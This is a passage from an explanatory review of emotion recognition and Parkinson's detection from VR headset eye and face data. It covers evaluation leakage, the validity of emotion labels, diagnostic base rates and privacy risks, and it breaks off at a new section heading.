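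Each user had only about 45 one-second windows on average, so 10% of a user's data is four or five seconds. If those seconds come from the same film as some of the test windows, at least part of the gain comes from the same leak between neighbouring windows. The F1 of 77.8% for calibration with 1% of the data is also puzzling, because 1% of 45 windows is less than half a window.

In Yang and colleagues' study, adapting on the start of each test clip raised the score from 0.52 to 0.84, while adapting on other clips raised it only to 0.70. The smaller rise is a better estimate of what a headset would gain from a short set-up session, but it is still optimistic because the test clips were familiar.

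### A test that would settle the matter

The remedy is to hold out people and scenes together, as Xu and Plataniotis did, and to divide the data into four parts:

| | Scenes used in training | Scenes kept out |
|---|---|---|
| **People used in training** | Training data | Known person, new scene |
| **People kept out** | New person, known scene | New person, new scene |

The bottom right part gives the score that matters for a product. The bottom left shows how much of a conventional score came from training on the same scenes. The training data includes nothing from the test people, so it can't contain a neighbouring window for any test window.

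Testing on new people and new scenes at once would leave less data for training. VREED, for example, has 34 people and 12 scenes. Researchers could split the people into five groups and the scenes into three, with one scene per quadrant in each scene group. Each round would test on one group of people watching one group of scenes, and train on the other people, about 27, watching the other eight scenes. The training data would be a little over half of the recordings, so scores would fall somewhat just because the model had less to learn from. After 15 rounds, every recording would have been used for testing once.

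Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is a model given only the scene and the time within it, like the timeline classifier for Spont-VR. If a sensor model can't beat it on known scenes, the result doesn't show that the sensor model detects anything about the viewer. The second is a run with shuffled labels, which shows what score the procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the data.

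Researchers could also compare viewers within a scene. If half of them found a tunnel frightening and half did not, knowing the scene doesn't help a model tell the two groups apart, so it has to use their signals. The labels for this test have to come from the viewers themselves, not from the clip's intended emotion.

Settings, including how to rescale a new person's signals, have to be chosen using only the training data. The rescaling itself should use only readings that a real headset would already have.

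The test also needs enough people. In Kunc and colleagues' study, the personal models' F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 across people. With that variation, an average over 39 people has a margin of error of about 0.05, and reducing it to 0.03 would take about 110 people. The test also needs several scenes for each emotion, because a fear score from a single held-out clip describes only that clip. If the product would calibrate to its user, the calibration recordings should come from scenes not used in the test and preferably be made on an earlier day, and the researchers should report the score with and without calibration.

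## Does a correct prediction show what a person feels?

Even if a model passes the strictest test, with new people and new scenes, its score depends on what the researchers counted as the right answer. This is usually either the emotion the scene was meant to evoke or the emotion the viewer reported, and the viewer may have felt something else.

### One scene, three answers

Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, showed 37 people eight 360° videos each in a headset, then interviewed them about how they had rated their feelings. One person watched a calm scene after a video with a lot of action. Expecting a jump scare, the viewer felt alert at first, and gave that as the reason for an answer on the questionnaire. Only later did the viewer realise that nothing was going to happen. Suppose a model predicts "calm" for this recording:

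| What the model could be predicting | Answer in this case | Is "calm" right? |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion the scene should evoke | Calm | Yes |
| The emotion the viewer reported | Alert | No |
| The emotion the viewer felt | Alert, then calmer | Not for the first part |

Even the last row comes from the viewer's own account in the interview, so it is a second report and not a direct measurement.

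Some participants reasoned that they should rate an earthquake video as negative because an earthquake is a negative event. A model that predicts "unpleasant" for such a viewer matches both the emotion the video was meant to evoke and the one the viewer reported, whether or not the viewer was upset.

Singh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of emotion labels taken from the task, outside observers and the participants themselves. The participants' own labels were the hardest for models to predict. That fits the Spont-VR result, where the viewing schedule alone predicted the labels far better than the wearer's face did.

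### Why a scowl may not mean anger

In 2018 Microsoft offered software that it said could detect what people feel from video of their faces. Its website described emotions such as anger and fear as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) review the evidence for that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argue that a scowl is a sign of anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who are not angry rarely do (specificity), and that both conditions must also hold across situations and cultures.

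The evidence for reliability is weak. The review cites a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies covering 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion, with anger at the top. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* reports that people in urban cultures scowl about 35% of the time when angry, a figure that includes partial scowls.

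Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. For example, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match gave the cheek-raising smile that researchers long took as a sign of real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second group, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Having an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

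People's expressions come much closer to the textbook faces when researchers ask them to pose. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a pose may mainly show what people believe an angry face looks like. If so, the headset model that named posed expressions correctly 73% of the time may have learned to recognize expressions that match those beliefs. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) found in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* that trained performers don't use a single face for each emotion either.

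The same face can also mean different things to different observers. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed gasp, the textbook face for fear, as a threat. *Context Reconsidered* describes a close-up photograph of a woman's face whose meaning seems to change once the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

A headset's software could use the scene as context, but that might raise its prediction score without adding any information about the individual wearer.

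### Bodily responses vary too

Body signals don't seem to identify emotions more clearly than the face does. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of bodily responses such as heartbeat and sweating to look for a distinct pattern for each emotion, such as one for anger and another for fear. Barrett and colleagues call it the most comprehensive analysis up to that point, and say that it and earlier analyses show no reliable relationship, even a probabilistic one, between an emotion and a specific set of bodily changes. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotions.

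Individual studies often find patterns that separate one emotion from another, but these patterns differ between studies, even when researchers use the same methods and clips and recruit from the same population. This may be part of why emotion models lose accuracy on new datasets.

Barrett worked on both the 2018 analysis and the 2019 review, so they are not independent. Not everyone reads the older evidence this way. Lench, Flores and Bench pooled studies of induced emotions in 2011 and claimed support for distinct emotions. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013), which Barrett also co-wrote, disputed that claim.

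The variation may not be random. Barrett writes in *Variation is the norm* that the body responds differently in different contexts, within one person as well as between people. Anger that makes someone shout may need a faster heartbeat than anger that makes someone go quiet. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that current sensors may be too crude to detect whatever regularity exists. A model might therefore learn how one person's body behaves in one kind of situation, but its developers could not assume that the same pattern means anger in someone else.

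### The case for a regular link

Paul Ekman and other defenders of basic emotions argue that each emotion has a typical expression, which people exaggerate, soften or hide according to social rules, so an angry person may not scowl. Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, whom his team asked to show how their faces would look in various stories. When 34 American students watched videos of nine Fore people and chose from six emotions, they picked the intended one 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. They scored 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, not reliably above chance. Because the faces were posed, the result shows that the two groups share some ideas about expressions, but not how often the Fore make those faces when they feel the emotions.

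Babies can't deliberately mask their faces, so studying them is one way to check whether social rules hide a regular link between emotion and expression. In one early study, babies scowled when a researcher took a cookie away, and the team called it anger. Members of that team later concluded that such faces went with distress in general. Barrett and colleagues find no support in infant studies for a fixed face for each emotion, although this could be because babies' expressions are still developing.

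Headsets could also be used to test whether social rules are the main cause of the variation. If they are, the typical faces should show up more clearly when someone is alone in a virtual scene, with nobody to hide their feelings from. The judo results suggest the opposite, that people make these faces less without an audience.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy wrote a companion article to the 2019 review. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of both articles, they count more than 20 emotions, which people express with the voice and body as well as the face. If they are right, studies limited to six emotions and the face miss much of what people show, and so would a headset that reads only facial movements. Barrett and colleagues respond that the evidence for the additional emotions has the same weaknesses.

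Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that emotions and their full textbook expressions occurred together with an average effect size of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions counted. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that emotions and expressions are not reliably linked. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. It argues that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and would have been larger if the analysis had included studies that follow the same person over time.

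Both sides can be right about the correlation of 0.30 between feelings and facial expressions. It is a strong result for a psychologist asking whether the two are connected at all, but a weak one for a headset that has to estimate what one wearer feels. If feelings and expressions both follow bell-shaped distributions, and one picks two moments at random, the moment with the stronger expression also has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

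Work published since then has moved some way towards the sceptics' view. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of new articles on how people produce expressions. In one, Lee and colleagues review 49 neuroscience papers and conclude that feeling and expression are at least partly separable, with control regions at the front of the brain influencing facial expression. Nikolic and colleagues, who include Sauter, a co-author of the 2019 companion article, accept that expressions are not a direct readout of an inner state. Citing Keltner's recent work, they still hold that emotions and expressions are linked consistently enough for observers to learn something useful from expressions.

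### Do arousal and valence escape the objection?

A system that predicts only arousal and valence doesn't need each emotion to have its own facial expression or heartbeat pattern, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to it. The babies' scowls, for example, were a reasonable sign of displeasure, even if they were a poor sign of anger. Studies in small, remote societies also suggest that observers can generally tell from a face whether someone feels good or bad, but not how activated the person is. Barrett and colleagues report that the Hadza could reliably match a face to a story only when the wrong faces differed from the right one in valence.

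This suggests using the face for valence and the body for arousal, as many headset studies in effect do. But these studies measured what observers think a face means, which can be wrong. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts* lists counterexamples such as tears at the birth of a child, apparent rage after winning at soccer and a smile of embarrassment. A model that judges valence from the face would tend to get all three wrong. Judging arousal from the body can also go wrong, because body signals can change for reasons other than emotion. For example, dim light and hard thinking both widen the pupils.

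Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in skin conductance or heart rate variability between exciting and calm videos, although participants gave higher arousal ratings to the videos chosen to be exciting. This may not mean that these signals are unrelated to arousal, because the analysis could easily have missed a difference. It reduced each recording to an average, and it used a test meant for two separate groups of people although each participant had watched both kinds of video. Skin conductance and arousal ratings did differ between the two sets of eight videos, but different people watched each set, so the differences could reflect the people or the videos.

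Mixed feelings are hard to record on rating scales. Some participants felt fear and excitement at the same time during a video of speed flying, and found the Self-Assessment Manikin difficult to fill in. A valence rating in the middle of the scale could come from someone who felt both emotions or someone who felt little.

### What people's own ratings can establish

Viewers' own ratings can show whether a model tells apart people who watched the same scene, but it is harder to establish whether those ratings match what the viewers felt. Barrett and colleagues note that people can have an emotion without noticing it, and that some people have trouble putting emotions into words, a condition called alexithymia. Other ways of identifying emotions also depend on someone's judgement. Before researchers can link a pattern of heartbeats to fear, someone has to decide which recordings are of fear,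 based on the person's report, an observer's opinion or their own view of how people react to spiders. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer the term "agreement" to "accuracy".

The interviews show that many things besides the feeling itself can affect a rating. One participant said that choosing between a three, a four and a five was "a very difficult task". Others pointed out that the same questions came after every video, which made it easy to answer without much thought. Some were excited simply to be trying virtual reality. One person found a scene calm until it went on too long and became boring. Another, who had decided not to react to a sad video, said, "I know this is sad, but I won't cry over it".

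These accounts also have limits. The participants were 18 to 33 years old and mostly well educated, and they explained their ratings afterwards. The interviewers also asked what had prevented them from feeling "the expected emotion", which implies that there was a correct one.

Replaying a wearer's face on an avatar, as two headset studies did to help people label their reactions, may also lose information. Peres, Dal Molin and Musse (2023), in *Can we truly transfer an actor's genuine happiness to avatars?*, converted photographs of happy people into computer-generated faces and measured both versions with the same software. In the generated faces, the raising of the cheeks was up to 80% weaker and the lifting of the mouth corners up to 45% weaker. The study did not use headset tracking, so the loss may be different in headsets, but people who see a weakened version of their own smile could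 underrate their reaction.

When a person's rating and a sensor disagree, the data alone can't show which is wrong. Singh and colleagues think people rate their interpretation of an event more than their bodily reaction to it. In an article summarised by Nikolic and colleagues, Ralph Adolphs, a co-author of the 2019 review, proposes treating emotional expressions as largely independent of conscious feeling. This lets researchers attribute emotions to animals and infants without deciding whether they feel them. If he is right, a headset could correctly detect an emotional state that its wearer doesn't consciously feel, and no rating could confirm it.

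### When the label is wrong

A headset might report anger when a trainee scowls while working out how a virtual machine fits together. How often this would happen depends mostly on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which studies rarely report. If trainees are angry in 10 of every 100 moments and scowl in 35% of those, they scowl in 3.5 angry moments. If they also scowl in 10% of the other 90 moments, that adds 9 more, and a system that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong in 72% of its anger reports. If they scowl in only 2% of the other moments, about 34% of its anger reports would be wrong. Either way, it would miss 65% of the angry moments.

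No physical measurement reliably identifies anger, so the trainee couldn't disprove the label with a better sensor. The trainee can, however, say "I wasn't angry". If the developers trained the model on self-reports, they used the same kind of evidence to decide whether it was right, so the trainee's statement should normally outweigh the prediction. If they trained it on posed faces or on the emotions that clips were supposed to evoke, the model never learned to predict what people say they feel, and its prediction deserves even less weight.

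What the trainee says they feel is weaker evidence when they have a reason to hide anger, for instance because an employer will see the result. Volunteers in a laboratory usually have no such reason, so scores from laboratory studies are little help in judging how far to trust either the trainee or the model.

Emotion recognition may also mislabel some people more often than others. Li (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, reports that expression software doesn't measure faces of different races the same way. An average error rate could therefore understate the risk for a particular wearer.

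## How does the accuracy compare with detecting Parkinson's disease?

Researchers use the same kinds of recording, and sometimes the same headsets, to detect Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is a useful comparison because doctors can diagnose it without asking people how they feel, so the correct answer is more certain than it is for emotion. Most published scores are also higher for Parkinson's, but the advantage shrinks when a model has to distinguish people with Parkinson's from people with similar diseases instead of from healthy people.

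### Why the disease shows in the eyes and the face

Parkinson's disease gradually kills nerve cells deep in the brain that make dopamine, a chemical messenger. Its best-known symptoms are tremor, stiffness and slow movement, and it also slows eye movements.

*Eye movement and pupillary response abnormalities measured using virtual reality* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the pathway that controls saccades. The superior colliculus, a cluster of cells in the midbrain, triggers them. The outer layer of the brain stimulates it directly, while the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help control movement, hold it back with a constant "stop" signal. When a person wants to look at something new, the basal ganglia briefly lift that signal. Dopamine helps them lift it, so when dopamine runs low, the signal stays too strong.

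| Sign | What happens | What an eye tracker can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short, slow saccades | The eye stops before the target and needs another jump | Length and speed of each jump |
| Unstable fixation | The eye makes small jerks away from a still point | Number and length of fixations |
| Poor pursuit | The eye falls behind a moving object and catches up in jumps | Eye speed divided by the object's speed |
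| Altered pupil reactions | The pupil's speed and delay differ from a healthy person's | Pupil width over time |

No single sign of Parkinson's is dependable, so models combine many measurements. In *Reflexive eye movement alterations are related to subclinical impulsive-compulsive behaviors*, patients took longer than healthy people to start an anti-saccade, a deliberate look away from a new object, but were no slower to look towards one. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in either delay.

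The disease also stiffens the face and reduces its expressions, a symptom called hypomimia. *Automated Parkinson's Disease Detection and Affective Analysis from Emotional EEG Signals* (Parameshwara, Narayana and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which patients moved their faces less than healthy people while watching emotional videos. An emotion model that relies on raised cheeks to detect amusement could therefore label an amused patient "neutral".

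### Telling patients from healthy people

The largest of the headset studies took place at a hospital in Dalian, China. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of Parkinson's disease by eliciting trait-specific eye movements in multi-visual tasks*, recorded 114 patients and 125 healthy people with a Vive Pro Eye, the headset that Yang and colleagues used for emotion. The patients had been ill for less than two years on average. Everyone did four tasks:

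- keep looking at a cartoon character while other objects popped up around it
- look at each mole as it appeared, in a version of whack-a-mole
- look away from a yellow shape, towards the mirror-image position on the other side
- follow a helicopter flying from side to side at 20 or 30 degrees a second

The team turned the recordings into measures such as fixation length, the delay before a saccade and the ratio of eye speed to helicopter speed. A neural network then classified people correctly 92.73% of the time, with an AUC of 0.97. Labeling everyone healthy would be correct for 52% of the whole sample. The network correctly identified 97.65% of the patients.

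The test group seems to have been small. The published percentages fit a group of 44 people, 17 of them patients, in which the network missed 0.4 patients and wrongly flagged 2.8 healthy people on average over five rounds. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. The network also scored 92.31%, equivalent to 24 of 26 correct, on a separate group of 15 patients and 11 healthy people. The team had excluded 19 people whose eye tracking was off by five degrees or more, but a product would have to deal with such people.

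The Quest Pro, a consumer headset, gave a lower score. In *Towards Automated Analysis of Gaze Behavior from Consumer VR Devices* (Schmitz, Plack and colleagues, 2025), 33 patients, most at an early stage, and 27 healthy people played a game of about four minutes. Pieces of fruit appeared one at a time and exploded into confetti when the player looked at them. The headset recorded gaze 70 times a second.

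The best model was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "Parkinson's". It combined features from a neural network with hand-designed ones, such as the speed of the eye's jumps. Some of the most useful features described how a person's results were distributed over the whole game, for example how often a response was unusually fast or slow. Without these, the accuracy of the best model using only hand-designed features fell from 82.4% to 71.3%.

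The headline accuracy of 82.4% may be high partly because it comes from the best of nine kinds of model, the weakest of which reached 64.8%. Software also picked the best features for each model, which may have raised the scores if it used data from the people held back for testing. The researchers don't specify whether it did. They describe the system as a research prototype, not a standalone diagnostic tool, and note that consumer headsets would need approval as medical devices.

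Zhao and colleagues studied 43 people with early-stage Parkinson's and 25 healthy people, who looked towards or away from objects shown in VR glasses. Patients' eyes moved towards a new object at an average of 207 degrees a second, compared with 280 for healthy people. But a model using only the basic eye-movement measures was right 63% of the time, the same as if it had always answered "Parkinson's".

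Accuracy rose to 79% when the team added measures of how strongly the pupil's width fluctuated at different speeds. Some of these fluctuations happened 12 to 19 times a second. Iris muscles are slow, so fluctuations that fast may come from eye movement or camera noise. They might still differ between patients and healthy people, but they would be weak evidence about the pupil itself. About two-thirds of the patients were women, compared with 44% of the healthy group, which could also have raised the model's accuracy.

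*Artificial intelligence–driven identification of Parkinson's disease using oculometrics*, a conference abstract by Han, Coito and colleagues (2026), reports on 81 patients in Zurich and Exeter who wore a headset-based medical eye tracker. The AUC was 0.96 in Zurich and 0.91 in Exeter. The healthy people came from a separate cohort, which can make a high score harder to interpret. The team matched each patient examination to one from a healthy person of the same sex and similar age.

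Matching removes differences in age and sex, but not in how or where the researchers made the recordings. If one group had a different examiner or a newer version of the software, for example, a model could tell the groups apart by that difference instead of by the disease. The 81 patients were asked to attend twice and supplied 132 examinations, but the abstract doesn't specify whether both visits by one person stayed on the same side of the split. Several authors work for companies, including machineMD.

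### Telling Parkinson's from similar diseases

People usually see a neurologist because something is wrong, and several diseases besides Parkinson's cause tremor, stiffness or odd eye movements. A neurologist therefore rarely has to decide between Parkinson's and perfect health. In *Automated eye-tracking for Parkinson's disease diagnosis*, Menke, Aslam and colleagues (2026) tested how well eye tracking distinguishes Parkinson's from good health and from other diseases, using the same equipment for both comparisons.

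The researchers recruited 90 people at a neurological institute in Phoenix, Arizona: 30 with Parkinson's disease, 30 with other movement disorders and 30 healthy. The second group included 11 people with essential tremor, seven with Huntington's disease and four with ataxia, which disrupts coordination. Each person wore a headset that recorded both eyes 250 times a second during two ten-minute sessions, with a break between them. The researchers averaged the two sessions.

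The analysis had two stages:

1. Decide whether the person is healthy or has any movement disorder.
2. If the person seems to have a disorder, decide whether it is Parkinson's or something else.

The researchers used a statistical method to select the most useful of 97 measurements for each stage, ten for the first and 14 for the second, and combined them with logistic regression. They trained the regression on nine-tenths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone.

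| | Healthy or any disorder? | Parkinson's or another disorder? |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.818 | 0.670 |
| 95% interval | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 83.4% | 67.7% |
| Specificity | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The second result is only modestly better than guessing, and its interval reaches almost to 0.5. It could also be too high, because the method seems, from the description, to have picked the measurements using everyone, including the people later held back to test the regression. With 97 candidates and only 60 people in the second stage, some measurements would separate the two groups by luck, and picking them this way would inflate the test result.

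An earlier search through many model settings had produced a higher AUC for the second stage, but the researchers set it aside as over-optimistic.

They also report that the two stages combined detected Parkinson's with 83.5% accuracy among all 90 people, with an AUC of 0.866. Always answering "not Parkinson's" would score 66.7%. The combined figure is hard to reconcile with the separate results for each stage. If the stages' errors were unrelated, together they would correctly identify only about 56% of Parkinson's patients (0.834 × 0.677) and wrongly label 31% of people with other disorders as having Parkinson's. Even with no mistakes about healthy people, accuracy would then be about 75%. The combined system used different cutoffs, but the team set one of them from these same participants' scores, so the separate results are a safer guide.

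Saccadous, the company that makes the device, paid for the study, and three of the five authors own shares in it. According to the paper, the company had no role in the data analysis. The researchers didn't record when patients had last taken their medication, which can affect movement.

### What a positive result would mean

Sensitivity and specificity don't directly answer the question a person with a positive result would ask, which is how likely it is to be right. That also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested:

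- share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of people tested who have the condition. The table applies the first stage of Menke and colleagues' test to 1,000 people, in a specialist clinic where 30% have a movement disorder and in a wider group where 1% do.

| | 30% have a disorder | 1% have a disorder |
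|---|---|---|
| People with a disorder | 300 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 250 | 8 |
| Healthy people | 700 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 257 | 363 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 49% | 2% |

In the clinic, about half of the positive results are correct, close to the 48% that Menke and colleagues report. In the wider group, only eight of the 371 people the test flags have a movement disorder. A negative result there also adds little, since it raises the chance of being healthy only from 99% to 99.7%. These figures cover any movement disorder, so even fewer of the people flagged would have Parkinson's.

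Jiang and colleagues' results imply a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 90%, which would do better. But if 1% of people had the disease, only about 9% of positive results would be right. With Menke and colleagues' sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.2% for half of the positive results to be right. A company that ran such a test on all its headset users would therefore alarm many healthy people for each patient it found.

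### The 95.6% from video of the face

One of the highest scores for detecting Parkinson's came from facial expressions, though they were recorded on ordinary video, not with a headset. *Facial expressions can detect Parkinson's disease* (Ali, Myers and colleagues, 2020) used videos collected through a website from 61 people with the disease and 543 without it. Each person made a smile, a disgusted face and a surprised face three times each, with a neutral face in between.

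Software estimated the strength of facial movements in every frame, and the team measured how much three of them varied during each expression. That gave nine measurements per person. In smiles, cheek raising varied less in patients (0.17 against 0.25), as expected with hypomimia. Inner brow raising varied more, which the researchers think may reflect a tremor of the eyebrows. The other seven measurements did not differ significantly between the groups.

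A model using all nine was right 95.6% of the time. That figure doesn't seem comparable with the 89.9% accuracy of calling all 604 participants healthy, because the team evened up the groups before testing. They used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending the measurements of real ones. The reported precision of 95.8% and recall of 94.3% would mean an accuracy of about 99% on the original sample, but about 95% on two groups of equal size.

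If the groups were equal, guessing would score 50%. Nearly nine in ten of the patients in the test were artificial, and a real patient held back for testing could have near-copies in the training data, because the blending was done before the test data was set aside. The 95.6% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many of the 61 real patients the model would find.

The groups differed in other ways too. The patients came from a university medical centre, while the comparison group answered Facebook advertisements or worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The patients were four and a half years older on average, and 64% were men, compared with 38% of the comparison group. If men and women smile differently on request, some of the accuracy could come from that difference rather than from signs of Parkinson's.

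### Emotion and Parkinson's from the same recordings

Parameshwara and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they predicted both emotion and disease from the same brain recordings. A Malaysian hospital had recorded 20 Parkinson's patients and 20 healthy people with a 14-sensor wireless EEG headset, without virtual reality, while they saw pictures and heard sounds chosen to evoke Ekman's six emotions. The researchers split the recordings into 13,193 five-second segments and trained several kinds of model on them.

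| Task | Best weighted F1, patients | Best weighted F1, healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| High or low valence | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| High or low arousal | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Six emotions | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 0.99 (both groups together) | |

On these figures, emotion is almost as easy to detect as Parkinson's disease, but the labels make the emotion tasks easier than they sound. Each label was the emotion the stimulus was meant to evoke, not the emotion participants reported feeling. Only sadness counted as low arousal, so always predicting "high" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.76.

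The main problem is that the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation while describing no step to keep each person's pieces of data in the same fold. Data leakage between neighbouring pieces may therefore have inflated the scores.

The leak is even more direct for Parkinson's disease. A person's diagnosis is the same in every piece of their data, so a model could predict it by recognising the 40 people from their brain signals, without learning anything about the disease. The near-perfect 0.99 is what one would expect whether the model detects the disease or recognises the people.

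Partly because valence was harder to read in patients, the researchers also conclude that the disease weakens the brain's response to valence. But the gap between 0.91 and 0.93 is much smaller than the standard deviation between test rounds, which was 0.07 for patients.

### Why the scores are not like for like

Models that distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people generally perform better than emotion recognition models. Schmitz and colleagues' best Parkinson's model achieved 62% of the largest possible gain over its baseline, and Zhao and colleagues' achieved 43%. For emotion recognition, Marín-Morales and colleagues' arousal model achieved 36% and Sribabu and colleagues' face model achieved 11%. At least four differences between the tasks help explain this gap.

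A fright may last only a few seconds, so it can give a model much less data than Parkinson's disease, which lasts for years. Schmitz and colleagues could average 127 eye responses from each player, which cuts random variation to about an eleventh (1 ÷ √127) of that in a single response. An emotion model that works on two-second windows may have only a few saccades to use. Doctors can also repeat a Parkinson's test a week later, when a fright would be over. Emotion is easier to detect in one respect, because a headset can compare a frightened wearer with the same wearer at rest, whereas someone with Parkinson's disease usually has no recording from before the illness.

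The labels also differ. Menke and colleagues cite research in which doctors' diagnoses were right only about 26% of the time in people with recent symptoms, but about 90% of the time after the disease had progressed and patients had responded to medication. Later symptoms, laboratory tests or an examination of the brain after death can correct a wrong diagnosis, but no later test can show that someone's rating of their own fear was wrong.

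However, the firmer label comes from studying patients who already had a diagnosis, so the Parkinson's scores measure how well a model matches their doctors' conclusions. Its accuracy could be much lower on people whose doctors are still unsure, who would benefit most from a test.

The eye tasks also help researchers because they have a correct place to look, which a 360° video doesn't. When a helicopter crosses the screen at 20 degrees a second, the software can measure how far a person's gaze is from it at every moment. Patients and healthy people also do the same tasks, so a Parkinson's model can't succeed by recognising which task someone was doing, whereas an emotion model can succeed by recognising which film they were watching.

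High scores on fixed tasks don't show that a headset could detect Parkinson's disease while its owner watches a film. But Schmitz and colleagues' fruit game looks much like ordinary entertainment, so a player might not realise it was also a medical test.

Accuracy also depends on what the model has to rule out. Menke and colleagues' test was much worse at telling Parkinson's from other movement disorders than from good health. When Schmitz and colleagues added a third group, 15 people with ataxia, their best accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.9%. Similarly, emotion models separate excitement from calm more easily than anger from disgust, which both Yang and colleagues' and Ortmann and colleagues' models often confused.

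When models are tested on people they were not trained on, Parkinson's detection is no longer more accurate than emotion recognition. Menke and colleagues' 0.670 is about the same as the AUC of 0.69 that Alghoul and colleagues got when they predicted high or low valence from a wrist pulse. The comparison is only rough, because both studies were small and predicting valence partly meant distinguishing arithmetic from a virtual beach. Menke and colleagues expect a proper test to need 300 to 500 patients from several centres, grouped by age, sex and how long they have had symptoms.

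## Who can infer emotions from headset data, and what can they do with it?

Anyone who has a headset's eye or face recordings can run an emotion model on them, even if the model is inaccurate. The headset's maker, app developers and server operators can all have some access, and other users see the wearer's avatar. Studies have documented some harms on a small scale, such as a smile that gave away a private reaction. The most serious harms people fear, such as advertising timed to a moment of distress, have not been documented.

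### From the cameras to other users

Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song (2023) reviewed 74 publications on privacy in virtual reality and traced how the data travels. Software in the headset turns raw sensor readings into measurements that an app can request and use to work out what to show next. If several people share a virtual world, the app also sends measurements to a server, which passes them on to the others' headsets. Filtering and compression make the data less precise along the way.

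For the eyes and face, the path looks roughly like this:

| Who has access | Eye data | Face data |
|---|---|---|
| The headset's own software | Infrared video, pupil size, gaze direction | Infrared video, blendshape coefficients |
| App developer | Gaze direction, on some headsets | Coefficients, on headsets that track the face |
| Server operator | Whatever the app sends | Whatever the app sends |
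| Other users | The avatar's eye movements | The avatar's expressions |

Raw video usually stays with the headset's own software, and the maker's staff can see it only if the headset sends it to the company. Apps' access to gaze data varies across the four headsets compared in *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026). The Meta Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4 can give apps a fairly raw stream of gaze positions, and Samsung's Galaxy XR offers a coarse or a fine version. The Apple Vision Pro reports only which item the wearer has selected.

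Coefficients alone are enough to attempt emotion recognition. Sribabu and colleagues' SpontNet model ran inside a Quest Pro while a film played and typically took about half a second to produce a result. A developer could therefore guess emotions without the camera video or a server, although many guesses would be wrong. Keeping the recordings on the headset doesn't prevent this, because the app could send out just the emotion label.

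Other users see only an avatar, but their headsets receive the data needed to draw it. Someone who altered the software on their own headset could probably save that data. They could also film the avatar and run expression-recognition software on the video. One company can have several of these roles. Meta, for example, makes the Quest Pro headset and runs Horizon Worlds, a virtual social space.

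### How inferred emotion differs from data a user hands over

A face-tracking headset can keep recording for the whole session, whereas someone who fills in a form chooses what to enter and knows when it is finished. In Sribabu and colleagues' study, the headset supplied between 57 and 70 sets of readings a second. At 60 sets a second, with 63 coefficients in each, an hour of recording produces about 13.6 million numbers, or roughly 54 megabytes at four bytes each. A company could easily store that for every user.

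Wearers also have limited control over what the recording contains. According to the survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, people don't move their eyes entirely voluntarily, so eye movements can be more objective than questionnaires. The survey cites research in which some people worried that a headset would detect their attraction to someone they couldn't stop looking at. Faces are easier to control, but hiding every reaction through a long session would be hard.

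A gaze position means little on its own, but an app's developer can match it to what the app was displaying there. Maynard and colleagues give the example of an app that shows many kinds of messages in a virtual lobby. If a user looks unusually long at messages about debt relief, the developer could conclude that they have money worries.

Sensors also add less when a developer knows what the viewer was shown, because the developer can often guess the typical reaction without them, as the timeline test on the Spont-VR recordings showed. The private information is how one viewer's reaction differs from the typical one, and current models infer that difference poorly.

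Finally, a company can analyse a recording long after making it. Someone who switches on face tracking so that their avatar can smile can't know what a later model might infer from the stored coefficients. Later analysis is in one respect easier than live analysis, because the analyst can use the whole session to work out a person's usual range, as Gnacek and colleagues did, while a live system has only the data recorded so far. Better models still won't recover everything, because some signals carry little information about emotion.

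### Linking the record to a person

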